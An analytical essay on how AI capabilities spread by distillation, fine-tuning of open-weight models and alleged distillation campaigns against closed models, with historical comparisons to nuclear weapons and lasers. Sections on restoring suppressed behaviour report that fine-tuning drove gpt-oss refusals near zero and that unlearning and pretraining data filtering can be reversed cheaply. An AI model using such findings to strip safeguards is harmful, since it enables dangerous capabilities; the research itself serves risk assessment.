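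One experiment with one pair of models suggests that a developer can't simply use the strongest teacher available. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger Qwen model, the student scored 51.6% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. That was lower than its 54.5% before this training and the 65.3% it reached with the specialist as teacher. With a second version of the method, the score fell to 0.4%. The corrections didn't work because the larger model's probabilities differed too much from the student's.

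According to *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), developers of several recent frontier models have used this method with multiple teachers. In the approach Ma and colleagues describe, the teachers are specialized versions of the developer's own model. So when a technical report mentions distillation, the teacher may not be another company's model.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a substitute for the missing probabilities. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts and trained a second model to tell them apart from the student's. The student then earned a higher reward the more its answers resembled the teacher's. On a test of chat answers graded by GPT-4o, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student rose from 50.0 to 52.1 with this method and to 50.6 with plain imitation. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

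The result suggests that developers can improve on plain imitation without seeing the teacher's probabilities. It doesn't show that the student became as capable as GPT-5-Chat, because the student started only 1.7 points behind and the test barely distinguished the two models to begin with.

A teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that it takes a capable grader to judge whether a model has converted an entire codebase to another programming language without losing any features, but not to check "1 + 2 = 3". The teacher can also critique the student's reasoning, remove errors from its training data, or write new tasks for it to practice on.

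### What the student's developer must supply

All of these methods need a pretrained model to start from, so the developer has to pretrain the student or copy the weights of an existing model. The developer also needs prompts that cover the skills it wants the student to learn, and Lambert says these are now often harder to get than the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) notes that the result depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the developer can get and how much compute it has for training.

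Reinforcement learning needs a lot of the developer's own compute because the student has to generate the attempts it learns from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1, was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each. That makes about 5.3 million attempts, each up to tens of thousands of tokens long. According to Interconnects, generating attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and another model's attempts can't replace the student's own.

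### Measured savings

DeepSeek's own distilled models give the clearest picture of how much a smaller student can retain. DeepSeek trained existing Qwen2.5 models on outputs from R1, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME, on an easier set of mathematics problems called MATH, and on the GPQA science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
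|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored about nine-tenths as high as R1 with about a twentieth of the total parameters. The smallest still did well on MATH, but its AIME score was almost two-thirds lower than R1's, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Testing only on MATH would therefore overstate how well distillation into a tiny model works.

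Epoch AI also estimated how much more pretraining an ordinary model would need to match the distilled ones. Distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI is suspicious of such a large difference. These figures exclude the compute DeepSeek used for the teacher, though a follower that already has access to a teacher can ignore it.

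Other evidence covers more skills but measures the saving less directly. Olmo 3's sixfold saving in training tokens is an upper bound on distillation's contribution, because the project also improved other parts of its training. OpenAI distilled its "mini" models from larger models that plausibly have several times as many parameters. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

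Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it. If "several" means three to six, the follower would still be at a 1.7-fold to 3.3-fold disadvantage. Distillation could save much more compute for a developer that cares about only one narrow skill. But Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad capabilities.

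The compute saving can be converted into time. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of S, and the cost of matching a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, a follower with a fixed budget can start earlier by:

time saved = ln(S) ÷ ln(g)

If distillation cuts the cost of reproduction by a factor S of three to six, it saves 1 to 1.6 years when costs fall threefold a year, and about 6 to 9 months when they fall tenfold. The faster costs are already falling, the less time distillation saves. Aaron Scher's rates of cost decline already include distilled models, so combining them with S would count some of the saving twice.

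A company that already has enough compute may save less time, because it still has to run the experiments and the reinforcement learning. Distillation may mainly help such a company spend less time collecting examples and get better results from its first attempts.

### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models through distillation, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude in breach of its terms. Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, but acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that companies routinely use on their own models.

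In a letter to two senators dated June 10, Anthropic made a larger accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, saying the activity took place between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters).

Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for Moonshot and MiniMax. Applying the same range to all four companies gives:

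| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main targets | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers on politically sensitive topics | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 288–720 billion |

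Lambert thinks the totals for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve post-training. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had about 20 billion tokens, and he considers a dataset ten times larger quite reasonable. He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect. That seems a little too confident, since Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1. But if many of DeepSeek's exchanges involved grading or political topics, they were probably shorter than Lambert's range and less useful for teaching a model to reason.

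CNAS overstates the volumes in Anthropic's February disclosure. CNAS says each company's share would exceed R1's entire fine-tuning dataset, an estimated 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude". But if CNAS's own total of 150 to 400 billion tokens were split equally among the three companies, each share would be about 8 to 21 times R1's dataset, and DeepSeek's actual share was far smaller.

The exchange counts come from Anthropic alone. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from another American policy organization, treats them as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment.

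The accusations against Moonshot grew after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July. US officials claimed that Moonshot had used distillation, but researchers pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). By September 30, OpenAI had publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

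In their advisory, the US agencies named StepFun and Z.ai as well as the four companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

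DeepSeek had already answered one of the accusations. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, the company's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which would have included some AI-written text. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes one reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who couldn't be completely sure but thought DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without such examples. The denial covers OpenAI's reasoning examples but not outputs from Claude or other models.

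### Do the dates fit?

The advisory lists American models that it says DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The list includes Grok 4 from July 2025, GPT-5 from August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late September. DeepSeek could not have used any of these three to train the original R1, and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give.

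DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may have combined the teachers for several versions into one list. That would explain some of the entries, but readers still can't tell which teacher supposedly contributed to which version. This confusion makes the advisory weak evidence that distillation explains R1's surprising success in January 2025, though DeepSeek may still have used distillation.

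The timing is closer for Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Freifeld reports that the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos models on June 12, 2026, and that Anthropic then disabled access to them worldwide. Moonshot unveiled K3 five weeks later. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3 or GLM-5.2, though it could help later models.

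Lambert is probably right that Fable 5 didn't contribute much to K3, because pretraining and most of the reinforcement learning must have been well under way by the time Fable 5 was released. A small late contribution is harder to rule out, because companies can start collecting data from a new model very quickly. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Fable 5 more plausibly contributed to K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built in the following months by giving K3 more post-training.

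Moonshot's list of alleged teachers also includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights, so using it as a teacher is very different from breaking the terms of a closed service. The earlier Claude models on the list came out long before K3, so the objection about dates doesn't apply to them.

### How much of the result comes from the teacher?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. Lambert and others who train models think it contributes much less. Lambert says distilled answers are mainly useful for early fine-tuning, when a model first learns a new skill. The developer then has to filter more data, refine the model's behavior and do extensive reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation is becoming less important because companies now do more reinforcement learning, so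 early fine-tuning accounts for a smaller share of the final performance.

Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, similarly argues that if Chinese companies lost access to American models, they could hire experts or have their own models attempt each problem many times and train on the successes. Zyphra trains on other models' outputs because that is much cheaper than paying human experts.

R1-Zero is the best evidence for this view. DeepSeek gave it no reasoning examples after pretraining and rewarded it only for correct answers in the required format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as R1's. R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek started R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. AI-written text in the pretraining data may have helped R1-Zero, but picking up a few stray examples from the web is very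 different from collecting them in an organized campaign.

Lambert also thinks developers often get better results from a smaller, less obvious teacher than from the most capable model. The teams behind Olmo 3 and OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning examples, had trouble switching to stronger teachers. If that is common, cutting off followers' access to the newest closed models would slow them less than those models' benchmark scores suggest.

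The growth of reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a teacher less useful, though. Beren says the real bottlenecks are things like the variety of practice tasks and errors in grading. A strong model could help with both. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and that some distillers try to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that this has much effect, because grading with another company's model is messy and using one as expensive as Fable throughout a large run would cost too much. Anthropic's totals don't show how many of the alleged exchanges went into grading and writing tasks, which would help settle the disagreement.

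CNAS argues that these campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they weren't working. It also says that Chinese researchers have spoken of relying on distillation, and that China has a less developed industry for expert-written data. This evidence supports the claim that distillation helps, but not that it is central to these companies' work. Even 720 billion tokens, the upper figure for Alibaba, would cost about $11 million at Kimi K3's output price of $15 per million. Closed models may cost more, but a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model could reasonably spend that much for a modest improvement.

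CNAS also explains why nobody can yet isolate the effect of distillation. To isolate it, analysts would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with distilled data and once without. They don't have the original model, the developer's own data or the distilled data, and each run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The results might also be out of date by the time they arrived, because developers keep changing how they use teacher models.

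Comparing finished models doesn't show how much distillation helped. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding tests than on abstract puzzles, which could be because coding is easier to distill or because the companies put more effort into coding, since it is more useful. Trends over time don't settle the question either. According to approximate figures from SCSP, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index grew from about 3 points in January 2025 to about 9 in November, even though the US agencies say several companies were distilling American models during that year. The gap might have grown even more without distillation, and SCSP cautions that convergence between the models doesn't establish its cause.

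### Between copying and reproduction

Distillation resembles copying in that the student model acquires behavior that another developer paid to discover. But the student's developer doesn't get the teacher's weights, and the student learns only the skills that the developer's prompts bring out and that the student can absorb. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the teacher's safety training may not transfer to the student.

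A developer that distills a model still has to carry out a training run, so distillation is mainly a cheaper form of reproduction. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so limits on chips and limits on distillation reinforce each other. Access to a teacher model can also replace some of the developer's own compute, because the teacher's provider runs the chips that generate the data. Lambert thinks this is a large part of distillation's appeal to companies that have more money than chips.

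A student model keeps what it has learned if its developer loses access to the teacher, just as a copied model keeps working after the original developer removes the files. But the student's developer needs access again to train on the outputs of the next generation of closed models.

Open-weight models weaken this dependence. If one company distills a closed model and publishes the student's weights, other developers can learn from the student without using the original. They can also see the student's output probabilities, a kind of information the closed model's customers didn't have. Chinese and American developers already influence each other's models, as with Thinking Machines Lab's use of Kimi K2.5.

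## What does fine-tuning add to a copied model?

In March 2026, the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model built by further training Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from Moonshot's base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's. Most fine-tuning uses far less. Anyone who fine-tunes a model copies its expensive pretraining and adds their own training, which can cost anywhere from less than $100 to more than the original run.

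### Adapters, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The cheapest methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. Suppose one part of a network is a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, or 16 million in total. A common kind of adapter consists of two thin grids, 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000, whose product has the same shape as the original grid. Training adjusts only the 128,000 numbers in the thin grids, 0.8% as many as in the original, and the computer adds the grids' product to the original weights when it runs the model. This saves a lot of memory but not as much computation, because every token still passes through the whole network.

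Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Each token then takes about as much compute as it did in pretraining, so the relative cost is simply:

share of the original compute = fine-tuning tokens ÷ pretraining tokens

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens, about 0.05% as many. Fine-tuning one model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly $100 of compute at 2022 prices.

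Large-scale reinforcement learning takes much more compute. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi base and released it in May. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's own share of the total compute at 85%. If that figure is comparable with Robinson's, Cursor's compute rose from 3 times the base's to 5.7 times.

These shares understate what Cursor gained from copying, because they leave out the experiments behind Moonshot's base.

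### How Cursor specialized Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidate models on programming knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code. The company also considered how efficiently it could run each model.

Cursor first continued pretraining the model on a large collection of text, mostly code. To check that this helped, it made three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning.

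The next stage was reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The model made several attempts at each task in a simulated Cursor session, with the same tools that customers' models use, and training reinforced the better attempts. The job used GPUs in three regions, and the cloud company Fireworks AI ran the copies of the model that generated the attempts.

Cursor compared the result with its base and with closed models:

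| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (base) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 improves on its base model, Kimi K2.5, by far the most on CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor's engineers and runs in the same software Composer 2 trained in. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5, which would put Composer 2 less than one point ahead. So at least part of the 25-point gain on CursorBench probably comes from fitting the model to Cursor's product.

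Cursor would reply that public tests miss much of what programmers need. The median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines for two versions of SWE-bench, and its instructions are much shorter and vaguer. That is a reasonable defense of the test, but Cursor's own benchmark still isn't independent. Some outside evidence supports the successor model, Composer 2.5, which ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

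Cursor's launch post did not mention Kimi. Moonshot confirmed the connection a day later, saying in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor was using the model under an authorized commercial partnership. Measuring the spread of open-weight models by counting the products that name them will miss some cases like this.

### Restoring behavior that the developer suppressed

Fine-tuning can specialize a model, teaching it to do a certain kind of work better. It can also bring back abilities the developer had trained the model not to use, such as answering dangerous questions. This takes much less training than specialization because the knowledge is still in the weights.

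OpenAI tested what fine-tuning could add to gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with strong technical skills and a seven-figure budget for compute, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Further training brought the model's refusals close to zero while preserving its scores on general tests. On one set of biology questions, the retrained version scored higher than human experts, whereas the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer.

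Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, rather than just train it to refuse to share it. But fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this unlearning, according to the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The methods evidently hide much of the knowledge without removing it.

Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also sometimes erode a model's safety training by accident, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They also note that one person can publish a modified version for everyone else to use. Most of the models in the LibreAGI archive are such modified versions. Forecasts of what determined users will be able to do should therefore give little weight to a model's refusals.

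### Teaching a model something it never learned

If a developer removes a subject from the pretraining data, the model has much less hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to bring back. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with text related to biological threats. They made a list of suspicious terms and, in their stricter version, removed every document containing at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. In the final phase, a less strict version used a second model to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged.

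The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. In a research agenda known as the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call data curation and filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

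But the hardest safeguard to remove can still be removed with little training. The 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used are a tiny fraction of the number used in pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that learn from protein sequences. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, but a full fine-tuning run to restore the ability cost only about $50. The models were fairly small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the $50 doesn't include the skill and data that the run requires.

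Stronger methods may make removed knowledge harder to restore through fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting it. A model with a billion parameters then needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, relearning would take about 6 billion tokens, or 1% of pretraining, which would be a real obstacle for a hobbyist but not for a company like Cursor.

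Filtering also has to be thorough. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such reduction, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that how well filtering works may depend on how developers do it. They think it works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for simple tendencies such as rudeness. O'Brien and colleagues found that even a well-filtered model can use the missing information if somebody supplies it in the prompt.

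### Can reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Fine-tuning can add facts relatively easily, since the model only needs to be trained on text that contains them. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can add new skills. Many researchers suspect that it mostly makes a model more likely to produce good solutions it could already find. If so, the model's average score should rise, but its best result from many attempts should stay about the same.

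Cursor saw both rise during Composer 2's training. This suggests the model learned to solve some problems it couldn't solve before, although the base model might also have solved them with thousands of attempts.

There is a simple reason why the base still matters. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

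A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 15% chance of producing at least one solution for training to reinforce in 16 attempts. If it succeeds in only 0.01% of attempts, the chance is 0.16%. When every attempt fails and the reward depends only on success, the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers can start with easier problems, show the model worked solutions or continue its pretraining, but all of these take more data and compute.

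Wallace and colleagues ran into something like this limit when they tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking. They trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, but its score on a separate set of professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Without hints, both gpt-oss and o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model, failed every simulated network attack. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, which have little to do with hacking.

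The biology results were better, but most of the improvement came from removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. The two were about equal on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

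Cursor gained much more from further training than OpenAI did in hacking, partly because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and carry out long tasks, which left less to gain. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was small and left out many skills. Cursor had far more tasks, added a round of pretraining and used more compute than had gone into the base model. The gpt-oss study is good evidence of what a skilled team could do with a moderate budget in 2025, but "worst case" is too strong a term for what it tested.

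### What spreads on release day

An open-weight model's published scores measure the model as its developer released it, but the release also makes available any capability that recipients can get out of the weights with further training. For programming in Cursor's software, any company with Cursor's data, skill and compute could raise the model's score from 36.0 to at least 61.3.

Fine-tuning can also keep improving a copied model without a new release from the original developer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports a substantial improvement over Composer 2, which came out two months earlier and was built from the same Kimi K2.5 weights from Moonshot. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and a new method that gives the model feedback on specific mistakes within a long attempt.

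Not everyone who downloads the weights gets the improved model, though poorer actors can do the same fine-tuning later as training gets cheaper. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because fine-tuning or even serving such models takes so much compute and expertise. Cursor sells access to Composer 2 through its own product, so its customers can use the added capability but can't copy it.

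Forecasters often have little evidence for estimating this potential. Wallace and colleagues complain that developers of open models have usually reported how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, which is little evidence of what it could do after retraining. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organization RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation standards for open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of standards PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them.

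### Why fine-tuners still need a new base

Composer 2 also shows the limits of fine-tuning a copied model. Cursor says the model still makes obvious errors of intelligence and coherence, and that it is probably smaller than closed models of similar ability. More reinforcement learning can fix some of these weaknesses, but it doesn't change the number of parameters or the architecture.

Cursor learned a lot from the project that would help it train a model from scratch, including how to train at low precision and keep a large job running when machines fail. But the project did not require it to choose an architecture or assemble a dataset for a complete pretraining run. Cursor also needed many more chips to train from scratch. In its May post, the company said it was training a much larger model from scratch with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If the comparison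 is with Composer 2.5 and the 85% figure is right, the new model would use about 67 times the compute behind the Kimi base.

In July, SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, which it had trained with Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the training used tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips and that SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Few companies that fine-tune open models will find a partner with comparable resources.

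The others have to wait for somebody to publish a better base. They can then reuse their training tasks, data and software, but not their trained weights, which generally won't fit a model with a different architecture. They therefore have to pay for much of the fine-tuning again with each new base.

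## Which historical technologies resemble copying, and which resemble reproduction?

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American atomic bomb in 1945 and still needed four years to build one. In 2017, attackers used a leaked American hacking tool around the world within a month of the leak. People cite both kinds of history in arguments about AI. Which kind applies depends on what the next actor must still make or buy once the first working example exists.

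Using a leaked program resembles copying, because it takes only an ordinary computer. Building a nuclear weapon resembles reproduction, because a government with a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, factories and several hundred engineers. Generic drugs are closer to copying, since a chemist can duplicate their molecules exactly, while biosimilars are closer to reproduction, since each manufacturer has to grow them in its own living cells. AI capabilities can spread either way. Using Kimi K3 requires accelerators, but matching a closed model requires a whole training run.

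The test should cover what it takes to make later units as well as the first. A country that has built one nuclear bomb needs more fissile material for the next, whereas a developer that has trained a model needs chips to run a thousand copies of it but no more training.

### Nuclear weapons

*Knowing Machines*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996), includes a chapter written with Graham Spinardi that gives approximate dates for the countries that developed atomic bombs. The last two columns below follow from those dates.

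| Country | Program began | First test | Years of work | Years after the first US test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 7 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 15 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 19 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | 29 |

France tested an atomic bomb 15 years after the United States, but it had no weapons program for the first ten of those years. Some French politicians opposed building a bomb, and many people thought only a superpower could do it, until Britain's test in 1952 suggested otherwise. The French program took five years, so using the 15-year gap to measure how hard the bomb was to reproduce overstates the difficulty threefold. Similarly, most of the 23 months between GPT-3 and Meta's replication of it had passed before Meta started.

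The Soviet atomic bomb program is the best test of what stolen information can do. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, was already working on his own design but decided that a copy would be safer.

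Fuchs's information let the Soviets pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had, but it didn't save them much of the remaining work. Khariton later said that his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people to staff the first design center, officials wondered why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number.

Britain also tried to copy the American bomb. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, an advantage the Soviets lacked, and they wrote a manual from memory. Yet Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union and had to change the design. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute part of the delay to a smaller budget and to other government bodies that wouldn't release skilled staff. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, but it suggests that money and priority can matter more than prior experience.

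Every country also had to produce its own fissile material, which no spy could supply in useful quantities. China's program involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to look for uranium. Iraq spent years buying equipment from Western companies, but by its defeat in 1991 it had not produced enough material for a single bomb.

A basic design seems to have been much easier to obtain. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how, in the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory in California hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from public sources. They produced a credible design within about three years. They didn't have to build it, though, and the physicists at Los Alamos had underestimated how much work building a bomb would take. The first plan for that laboratory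 called for 18 physicists and 20 assistants, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

It's hard to say how long a country would need to build a bomb if it were given the material, because almost every program had to produce material and work out a design at the same time. The exception is Livermore, which opened in September 1952 with access to the American stockpile and Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests failed, and it had no success until March 1955. But Livermore was deliberately trying new designs, so its record doesn't show how long copying an existing one would have taken.

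Nuclear weapons therefore spread by reproduction, and their spread is a fairly good guide to some parts of AI reproduction. Fuchs's package was like a full technical report on a model, perhaps with some of the training code. The recipient learned from it what to build and which approaches to skip, but still had to do the building. The later countries also knew from the start that the weapons could work. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made the step faster than the Americans had.

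The comparison with nuclear weapons fails for a model whose weights are public, because nobody can duplicate a finished bomb by copying a file. It also fails over time, because the compute needed for a fixed AI capability keeps falling and the uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen in the same way. Toner asks readers to imagine a world in which it did. Inspectors could watch the large enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to worry about anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In reality, a country that couldn't afford a bomb program in 1960 had no reason to expect the price to drop to a tenth by 1961.

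In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that countries could enforce limits on nuclear weapons, at least to some extent, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. This is true of copying a model's files but too strong as a claim about AI in general, since a frontier training run and a large service both need huge numbers of advanced chips. Chips differ from enriched uranium mainly in that they have many ordinary uses and that a given capability needs fewer of them each year.

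### Knowledge that people can't write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi were mainly interested in tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how, and nobody learns to ride from a list of instructions. The two sociologists interviewed American weapons designers, who used computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that they still needed judgment, which they had acquired by working with experienced colleagues and testing bombs.

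The designers had a reason to say that their work required judgment. At the time, governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and a laboratory that claimed it could do everything by computer would have weakened its own case for testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but point out that the few laboratory staff who favored a ban didn't deny the role of judgment either.

Harry Collins, another sociologist, found the same thing in a much cheaper technology. The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory first operated one in 1968 and kept it secret until early 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to, as Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set*. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

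None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had all learned through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between laboratories, and even after a visit the first attempt often failed. One group built what it thought was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

He later explained one cause of these failures in Physics Today's *Q&A*. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the wire to the upper electrode too long, and the wire's electrical properties stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up close to the electrode. The diagram was correct, but nobody had known the length of the wire was worth mentioning.

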